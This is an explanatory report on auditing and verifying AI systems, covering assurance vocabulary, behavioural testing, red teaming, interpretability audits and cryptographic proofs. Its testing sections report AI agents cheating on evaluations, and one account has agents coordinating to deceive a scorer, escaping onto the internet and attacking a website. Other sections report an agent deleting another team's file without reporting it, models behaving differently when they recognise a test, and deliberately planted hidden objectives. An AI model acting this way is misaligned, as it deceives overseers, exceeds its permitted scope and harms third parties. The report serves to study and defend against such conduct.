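# Verification and Auditing of AI Systems: Tools, Market and Influence on Global Standards

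## What does it mean to verify or audit an AI system?

AI assurance means producing evidence that outsiders can rely on about an AI system or the company that developed it. It includes laboratory tests of a model, inspections of a company's records, technical proofs and formal certificates. The term comes from accountancy and has spread to fields such as cyber security. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) breaks the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks against agreed benchmarks, and communicating the result.

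Other industries have long had independent checks. Outside testers crash-test cars, and drug companies cannot certify their own medicines. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developer or a firm it picked. This slightly overstates the problem, since government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release.

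In September 2026 a White House accord committed some of the largest AI companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and stands to gain from strict entry rules, but the complaint has substance because even the basic terms lack settled meanings. EY's *AI assessments* found that policy texts use "assurance", "audit", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and "audit" sometimes even covers investigative journalism. Assurance firms told a group of British regulators that there was no agreement on which services count as AI assurance, according to the DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024).

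The most settled vocabulary comes from outside AI. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines the terms for checking products, services, organisations, people and claims. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements.

### A bank buys a refund agent

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI agent that handles customer refunds. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the transaction, and grants or refuses the refund. Its supplier, a software company, built it on a model from a frontier developer, one of the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The supplier promises that the agent never pays out more than $200 without human approval and treats customers of all ages alike. Five activities could help the bank decide whether to believe these promises.

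| Activity | What it would check for the bank | Who would do it | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How often the agent pays false claims or refuses good ones | A testing laboratory or the bank's own engineers | Test report with methods and scores |
| Verification | Whether one specific claim is true, such as the $200 limit | A technical assessor with access to code and payment logs | Statement that the evidence supports or refutes the claim |
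| Audit | Whether the agent, and the supplier's management of it, meet criteria fixed in advance | An audit firm | Audit report with scope, findings and a conclusion |
| Certification | Whether the agent or the supplier meets a published standard | A certification body | Certificate for a stated scope |
| Accreditation | Whether the certification body is competent and impartial | An accreditation body | Formal recognition for particular kinds of work |

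An evaluation may show the bank that its agent pays three false claims in every hundred, but somebody still has to decide whether three is too many. The test may also fail to measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, separates generating facts from analysing existing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ so much. For example, someone who can trick the agent into paying a fraudster may not be good at judging a supplier's whole case for safety.

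Verification is a narrower term, which ISO/IEC defines as confirming truthfulness through objective evidence and applies to events that have already happened or results already obtained. For example, one can use payment logs to verify that the refund agent stayed under $200 all last year. Checking whether it will suit this bank's customers next year is validation, which the standard defines as confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible. Software engineers also speak of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies a requirement. The British guidance gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a consultancy to do this for a mortgage model. For the refund agent, formal verification suits the few lines of code that block large payments far better than the language model used to decide whether a customer's story is true.

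An audit differs from other evaluations in that its criteria exist before the work begins. Definitions vary in how much an audit covers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) confines audits to a system's outcomes, mostly after its release, and reserves "assurance" for work that also examines how the system was built. ISO/IEC's definition also allows audits of processes and management systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls for auditors to examine a frontier developer as a whole, including its security and internal decisions. It also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit's conclusions. The wider usage is more practical here, because a bank that wants to know how its supplier handles complaints and software updates would ask for an audit of those processes.

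The bank should also look at what the auditor tested. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes three conditions from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence at the same level as the requirement. AI audits often don't meet these conditions. The third matters a great deal for the refund agent, which consists of a model, a payment system, a customer database and the staff who approve exceptions. Even a flawless test of the model would not show whether the payment system will send the same refund twice. It also would not have warned Belo, an Argentine financial start-up described in the paper, that it would lose access to Anthropic's Claude. Belo lost access without notice, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts.

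Certification turns an assessment into a public statement. Only a third party can certify; if a supplier announces that its own agent meets a standard, ISO/IEC calls the statement a declaration. A certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it. Its scope also needs careful reading. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers the supplier's management system, so a company could hold one and still sell an agent that approves unjustified payments when a customer tells it a sad story.

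### First, second and third parties

A supplier that tests its own agent is carrying out a first-party assessment. If the bank tests the agent before signing the contract, the assessment is second-party, because the bank has an interest in using the product. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product.

Under ISO/IEC's rules, a consultant who works on a supplier's behalf and under its control performs first-party assessment, even if someone else employs the consultant. A review advertised as "external" may therefore still be first-party. Assessments by consumer-protection regulators count as second-party, because the standard treats these regulators as representatives of users. Writers on AI are less strict. Brundage and colleagues count testing by government institutes as third-party assessment, and Kim and colleagues require only that the assessor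 come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, the latter definition would include an employee of the same company who works on a different team.

ISO/IEC warns readers not to confuse the labels "first party", "second party" and "third party" with the parties to a contract, so a certifier can take the supplier's fee and still be a third party. The standard also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier that hopes for next year's contract may be independent but not impartial.

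In American policy debates, "third-party assessment" refers to several different arrangements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists audits of particular uses, independent verification organisations that would certify models against specific claims, a government body that would approve systems before release, and outside assessors embedded in AI companies.

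### From standard to assessor to accreditor

A third party's opinion is hard to use if every assessor applies its own criteria. The British guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Established industries therefore divide the work. A standards body such as ISO brings companies and researchers together to write the criteria, an assessor applies them to a product or an organisation, and an accreditation body checks the assessor.

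For the bank, the chain could start with ISO/IEC 42001. A certification body compares the supplier's procedures with that standard and issues a certificate. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), Britain's only national accreditation body, then examines the certification body's competence and impartiality. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers when the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025.

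The roadmap considers three ways to raise the quality of assessors: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting their firms. It prioritises certifying individuals, mainly because the other two have too few standards to rely on, and those are too new. BSI, the British standards institution, already sells a testing service for algorithms and datasets that uses an ISO/IEC document on measuring bias. The government thinks process certification could help one day, but worries that it would suggest a consensus on method that does not exist. Individuals can also buy certification of their skills in AI assurance, but in 2025 none of the organisations offering it had UKAS accreditation.

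Even with a complete chain, the bank still has questions to ask. ISO/IEC allows the owner of an assessment scheme, the organisation that maintains its rules, to also act as an assessor. An accreditor's authority can come from contracts or market acceptance rather than government. Accreditation covers specific activities, so a laboratory accredited for one kind of test may not be accredited for another. Desai advises executives to find out who did the assessment, whether they had the right expertise, what they left out, and whether the same firm helped design the safeguards it then approved.

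### Why a published report is not enough

The supplier might offer the bank something simpler, a public report stating that the agent resisted 98% of attempted frauds in the supplier's own tests. To judge that figure, the bank would need the attempts themselves, the records of the failures and the agent's instructions. The supplier has legitimate reasons not to publish this evidence, because it would show fraudsters which stories work and might expose the data of other banks' customers.

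Frontier developers are in the same position on a larger scale. Some already withhold details of how their models might help someone build chemical or biological weapons, and they may run their most dangerous systems only internally, where no outsider can test them. Brundage and colleagues add that readers of public reports often cannot tell under what conditions a test took place, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. More disclosure would help with some of this, but not where secrecy is justified or where the reader lacks the expertise to interpret the material.

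An outside assessor can read confidential evidence under a non-disclosure agreement and share only a conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, and gives the example of the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Assessors also keep some material secret, such as test questions, because the next model may be trained on any they publish.

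Under this arrangement, the bank has to trust the assessor instead of the supplier, and it cannot fully retrace the assessor's reasoning. The assessor's competence and independence therefore matter most when the evidence is secret, and checking the assessor is more useful than getting another polished report. Some projects avoid this problem by using only evidence that their readers can also see, which makes their findings less accurate. AI Lab Watch, which rates developers on safety, at first marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little. Buck reports that some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible.

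### Who supplies assurance and who buys it

Non-profit evaluators such as METR test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and review developers' own risk reports. The main government institutes doing related work are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

Specialist start-ups sell technical tests, software for managing AI risks, or new certificates. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. Accounting firms such as EY have long experience of examining companies' internal controls. Start-ups and accountants have begun to combine their approaches. In October 2026, the American accountants' body AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance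 Certification*). It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of how a service company protects systems and data, and includes new tests of the agent every quarter. Frequent retesting makes sense for a product like the refund agent because an update to the underlying model can make an old conclusion misleading within weeks.

Testing and certification companies, such as BSI and Schellman, check products and organisations against published standards, as they did in other fields before AI. British regulators found in 2024 that large audit providers were more likely to run full technical audits, while small ones with less experience often reviewed only governance.

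Frontier developers commission outside assessments of their own systems. According to the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, outside assessors can test a safety conclusion by a different method, or add expertise and staff when a developer's own teams are stretched. Companies that build products on frontier models, like the supplier of the refund agent, buy reports and certificates to show to their clients. Banks, hospitals and public agencies commission checks of systems they plan to use. Insurers need to know which risks they are taking on, and investors need to know what they are paying for. Governments use assessments both as buyers of AI and as regulators. The organisation that relies on a certificate is often not the one that paid for it, as when a bank relies on a certificate that its supplier bought.

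### Checking AI and checking with AI

Market reports often mix the auditing of AI systems with the use of AI to inspect other things, such as cameras that spot cracked bottles on a production line or programs that search a bank's ledger for errors. In September 2026, Cherry Hill Advisory began selling external quality assessments by a team made up mostly of AI agents (Gaetano, 2026, *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*). Such a service may be useful, but it doesn't show whether the agents themselves are reliable.

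An assessment counts as AI assurance if its target is an AI system. Davis and colleagues applied this rule when they selected studies for their review, leaving out papers that used AI only as a tool for evaluating something else. In some assessments, AI is both the tool and the target. For example, an assessor might use one model to write ten thousand awkward refund requests and send them to the bank's AI agent. This work is AI assurance because the agent being tested is an AI system.

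## What can testing a model establish?

In behavioural evaluation, an assessor gives a model inputs, records what it does and scores the results. The assessor doesn't need to know what happens inside the model, so the bank in the refund example could do this with an account and a budget. Tests can measure what a model can do, what an attacker can make it do, or what it tends to do when nobody is attacking. A good result on one kind of test is poor evidence of how the model would do on the others.

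### Capability tests

A capability test is a set of tasks whose answers the assessor can check. For the refund agent, it might be a thousand old complaints that experienced staff have already decided. For a frontier model, it might be a set of software bugs or a mock company network to break into. The score is the share of tasks that the model completes.

A model's success at a task is much stronger evidence of its abilities than its failure. A model that breaks into the mock network can break into networks like it, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or different tools. This is a problem for developers, who often want to show that a model cannot do something, such as guide a novice through making a weapon. Assessors can make failure stronger evidence by giving the model every advantage that a real user would have. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook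 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. That approach would underrate a modern agent, which can write code, run it and try again.

High scores can mislead too. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task using information it would not have in a realistic setting. For example, an agent asked to fix an old software bug may look up the published fix.

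Some agents go further and break the rules of the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for this in its own evaluations, counting a run as cheating if the model left the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, but every frontier model in the institute's cyber-security tests tried to, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. The institute used another language model to read the full record of each run. Because this monitor may miss cases, the institute treats its counts as lower bounds.

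Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an extreme case from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working in isolation on ExploitGym, a cyber-security benchmark, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents also escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. The benchmark's score would not have captured the capability they displayed.

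### Red teaming

Red teamers act as attackers, sending the model messages designed to make it break its rules, and record whether each attempt succeeds. For example, they might invent a story to persuade a refund agent to pay $5,000 without approval. One success proves that the safeguard can fail, but a thousand failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it will hold, because the next attacker may be more skilled or have a new idea.

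Gray Swan (2025), an AI testing company, ran a public red-teaming contest with UK AISI in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, a rate of about 3.4%. These participants were volunteers competing for $171,800 in prizes. Ordinary customers would presumably elicit such behaviours far less often, while a criminal who found a pretext that worked would keep reusing it. The transcripts of successful attacks are therefore often more useful than the rate, because a developer can use them to repair the model.

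### Tests of a model's tendencies

A model may be capable of fraud but never attempt it. To measure a model's tendencies (also called propensities), an assessor builds a scenario in which the model could misbehave, doesn't instruct it to, and counts the runs in which it does. The result is a rate of misbehaviour for that one kind of situation. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

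OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in early summer 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic examined four OpenAI models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's scenarios were simulated, difficult and often long, and did not represent ordinary use. Such scenarios can bring out behaviour that would rarely appear in ordinary testing, but they can't be used to estimate how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

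Comparisons between models are uncertain for a related reason. Anthropic cautions that if one model misbehaves less often than another, the researchers may not have found the version of the scenario most likely to make that model misbehave.

Somebody also has to decide which runs count as misbehaviour, and both people and language models can be unreliable judges. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works only for loopholes the designer thought of, so catching an agent that invents its own still requires a judge.

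### One model investigates another

Writing scenarios and reading transcripts takes people a long time, so researchers have begun to give both jobs to models. In automated auditing, an investigator model converses with a target model, uses any tools it has, and reports suspected problems that someone can then check. One such program, Petri, expands short instructions into long conversations with the target and scores the transcripts for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

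To test how well investigators can do this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with known hidden behaviours. They trained each model, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, to adopt one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to disclose it.

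The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined each target 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten correct, which is a generous rule.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. With that tool, a helper model writes many text fragments and the target continues them outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. Summaries of Petri's conversations lowered the overall rate slightly, to 30.9%, but helped with one behaviour, deference to users, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

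Success also depended heavily on how the target had learned its secret. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents. It helped little with models that had learned from example conversations and had then been trained not to confess by the tougher of two methods. It is unclear which of these a real model with hidden aims would resemble. Every target had a secret, so the success rates do not measure how often an investigator would wrongly suspect a model that had none. A suspicion from an automated audit is a good reason to look further, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

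### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the refund agent handles 3,000 test complaints without a single wrongful payment. Let p be the true chance of a wrongful payment on any one complaint. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

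For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the bound is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. An agent that failed at that rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 3,000 runs, and if it handled a million complaints a day, it would make about 1,000 wrongful payments daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 runs are not enough to show this.

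The bound falls only in proportion to the number of tests. To lower it to one failure in a million, the bank would need three million clean runs, which may be feasible for short refund requests but not for tasks that take an agent a whole day. The supplier's promise to treat customers of all ages alike is even harder to check, because each age group needs its own bound. If the 3,000 complaints fall evenly into six age groups, each group has only 500, and the bound for each is 0.6%.

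The trials must also be independent. Three thousand rewordings of the same ten stories are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Finally, the formula assumes that the tests resemble real use closely enough for the agent to fail equally often in both. The bank can make its tests more realistic by drawing cases at random from past complaints, but it has much less control over whether the agent can distinguish a test from real use.

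### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluators found signs of it in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, especially where the scenario was strange. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic still judged the model safe but called the finding an "urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that researchers from the MATS training programme and the evaluator Apollo Research studied 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

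Recognising a test does harm if it changes how the model behaves, and an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* suggests that it does. Covert behaviour (misconduct that the model conceals) became more common when researchers deleted a model's reasoning that it was in a test, and rarer when they inserted such reasoning into cases that had lacked it. The effect was incomplete, possibly because deleting the visible words does not remove everything the model has picked up about its situation.

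This undermines the 3/n calculation. The bank doesn't know how many of its tests the refund agent recognises. If the agent recognises 90% of them and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. At a million complaints a day, that bound allows up to 10,000 wrongful payments a day. If the agent recognises every test, the clean runs set no bound on how often it fails at work.

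A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this with Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known AI figures, 70 invented people at the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's name, job and email address in the places where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally stores such details. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. Claude had to predict its own conduct in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to requests that were close to harmful.

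On average, the differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It graded slightly more harshly, but refused borderline requests no more or less often. Some individuals produced much larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the general public. Claude was also less suspicious of her borderline requests, and more suspicious of those from Emily Bender, by 14 points.

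The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower with Askell for 22 of the models, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. They chose Askell because her effect on Claude was so large, so this comparison may miss people who have a larger effect on other models. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect, and Askell ranked 45th.

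Most of these measurements concern confidence and grading, and the researchers say the behaviour is not obviously harmful. None of the findings shows a model hiding a dangerous ability. But they undermine the assumption that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. An auditor who logs in from a well-known safety organisation may see slightly different behaviour from what a customer sees, and one who uses invented names and companies may miss behaviour that appears only with real, important people.

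Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a less useful remedy. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning records in the comparison. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although the behavioural shifts persisted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

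Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample a model's conduct when it has no sign that it is being watched. For the bank, this would mean checking a random selection of real refunds every week. Steinhardt objects that sampling does not let an assessor anticipate problems. He is right that sampling comes too late to prevent a rare disaster, but a refund agent's individual mistakes cost little, so sampling its real decisions is probably the best check available. For frontier models, sampling would require access to real users' conversations or to a developer's internal work, which an embedded evaluator might get.

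Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. UK AISI gave models internet access in cyber-security evaluations with some safety filters switched off, and agents took actions against real systems. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was not sure when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. Alarming behaviour in a test, like good behaviour, may therefore not show how a model would act if it knew the situation was real.

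### Looking inside the model

A model may behave differently depending on who is watching, so researchers can also examine the computation that produces its behaviour. As a language model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that a person can label. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a trait such as honesty. An activation oracle is a second model that describes activations in ordinary language. These tools require access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for frontier models.

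The best-known trial of such tools in an audit is a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They deliberately gave a model a bad objective and hid it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) explains that they did this with an exploitable reward model, the automatic grader that scores a model's answers during training. The model learned about flaws in such graders and learned to exploit them, aiming for answers the grader would score highly even where users would not want them. It also learned not to reveal that it was doing this.

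Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three that found it could examine the model's weights and training data, and they combined sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and adversarial questioning. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and failed. The experiment showed that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, and it is a strong argument for giving auditors more than chat access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability on its own, because access to the training data was such a large advantage. The experiment also tested only one model with one planted objective, and a real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find.

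*AuditBench* is a broader test with less favourable results. On models that had learned their secrets from documents and been trained less heavily against confessing them, five tools that use model internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, compared with the 35.5% that the investigator achieved by chatting.

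The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was part of the problem. Some tools surfaced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but the investigator used them too little, could not distinguish useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available by late 2026, and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. For now, the evidence supports using interpretability to suggest leads, which an auditor then confirms by testing behaviour.

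Internal tests work better on narrow yes-or-no questions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that probes could distinguish test settings from real ones in 15 open models, and that the signal was stronger in larger models. An assessor might use such a probe to flag runs in which a model has recognised the test but does not mention it. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not act on it. A probe also cannot describe an unknown objective. For that purpose, *Spilling the Beans* proposes training a model to report its own objectives. An outside assessor would need permission to retrain a copy of the model.

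### Gray Swan's tracker in December 2026

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched a free public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It combines red teaming with tests of tendencies, and the company keeps the test questions private. The results for three models released in November look like this:

| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological weapons safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the agent cheated |
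|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The cheating benchmark covers 20 models. The two worst were Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. The gap between these scores and those near the top is hard to explain by chance, but the order near the top is much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers almost the whole range between Astra's score and Neon's.

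The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. By the 3/n rule, even if a model never cheated in 125 independent runs, its true cheating rate could be as high as 2.4%. Repeats of the same scenario are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Gray Swan also runs regular red-teaming contests. In the one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. The attempts succeeded 2.8% of the time, and only about a quarter of the participants broke a model at all. Attempts on the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, succeeded 0.3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. A supplier that relies on such a model should therefore also limit how often each customer can try to break it.

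The rankings change with the hazard. Google's newest Gemini models trail the leaders on cheating but are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that attackers with 15 attempts had a 94.3% success rate against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A refund agent reads messages and attachments from strangers, so the bank should give the prompt injection benchmark more weight than the others.

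Gray Swan says that it pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to developers. The bank can use the tracker to rule out poor models cheaply before it tests the complete agent on its own complaints. But each score applies to a particular release, so the bank would still need proof that its supplier is running the release Gray Swan tested.

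## What can cryptography and hardware verify without revealing secrets?

After testing a refund agent, the bank still can't see which model answers its customers. The supplier could switch to a cheaper one on busy days, and the bank might notice only slightly worse replies. An auditor of a frontier developer also needs to know which model ran, as well as what data went into it and where the chips were. The developer could settle all this by handing over its code, data and model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. But anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying for it, so developers guard them closely.

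Cryptographers and chip makers have built tools that let a developer prove some of these facts while keeping the material secret. The tools differ in whom the bank has to trust and how close they are to everyday use.

| Tool | What it could show the bank | What the bank must trust | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model someone inspects later is the one the supplier named today | A standard hash function | Everyday software |
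| Attestation | Which software a machine is running | The chip's maker | On sale |
| Audit inside secure hardware | A particular model earned a particular score | The chip's maker and the test's author | Prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model produced a particular reply | The mathematics and the checking program | Prototype |
| Re-running a sample | Nearly all replies came from the declared model | Whoever re-runs them | Research software that needs the weights |
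| Proof of training | How the developer made the model | Depends on the method | Research on small models |

### Commitments

A developer can use a commitment to identify a model without revealing it. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. Changing one weight changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. An auditor who later gets access to the weights can hash them again and compare the result with the published string.

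Many systems hash a model's weights in a tree. The developer cuts the weight file into pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until a single string remains. To show that one piece belongs to the model, the developer reveals that piece and one neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For a model cut into a million pieces, this takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. An auditor can check small parts of a model this way without seeing the rest.

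Plain hashing takes very little time. Commitments that support zero-knowledge proofs take longer. FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, takes 2,324 seconds (about 39 minutes) to commit to a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Solberg (2026) in *Sable*. The developer does this only once per release. The bigger weakness is that a supplier could commit to one model and serve another, so the bank needs a way to link the commitment to the machine answering its customers.

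### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can set aside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an encrypted area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs a report of the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A customer, such as a bank, checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with those of software it has approved. If that software also hashes the model's weights, the signed report identifies the model too.

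The bank now has to trust the chip's maker, and enclaves have had flaws. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) mentions side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from things like timing, and attacks that trick the chip about where its memory is. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's own paper on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its secure mode covers. This is a problem for auditing because the company under audit may have the machine in its own building.

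Attestation is the most mature way to identify what a machine is running. Google uses it in production, comparing each machine's report with internal reference values. This protects Google from tampered machines, but outsiders can't repeat the check without those values. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company, published what they called an early sketch of a design in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose start-up measurements match expected values. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that attestation ties customers to particular chips with secure modes and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

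### Audits inside an enclave

The test can also run inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in which the auditor and the model's owner keep their secrets from each other. Both first check the enclave's signed report. The auditor then sends encrypted questions and test code, and the owner sends the encrypted weights. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed statement that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. A public log stores the statement. Later, an enclave that serves the model to customers can attach a similar statement to each reply, so a customer can confirm that the audited model produced it.

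The bank could use this to test the refund agent on real complaints without showing them to the supplier, so the supplier could not train the next version on them. The supplier also would not have to reveal the agent's instructions.

The prototype ran a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It generated fewer than two tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the $0.12 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU, because the enclaves ran only on general-purpose processors. The same kind of processor without an enclave cost $2.61, so the enclave roughly doubled the cost. Compression and a smaller context also lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4%.

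Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with secure modes to cost as little as five times the normal price. In 2025 those GPUs could not yet share one enclave, which ruled out models too large for a single chip. The parties could also repeat an audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But the weights would be exposed if any maker's enclave failed.

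Secure hardware does not improve the quality of a test. An enclave will sign a score whether or not the benchmark is well designed, and a model that can detect when it is being tested can still do so inside an enclave.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement is that the model behind a given commitment produces a given reply to a given prompt. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights or trust a chip maker. The provider runs the model, records the intermediate results and commits to the record. It then has to answer random challenges that it could not have predicted when it committed. If the record doesn't follow the model's arithmetic, the provider has only a tiny chance of answering them correctly.

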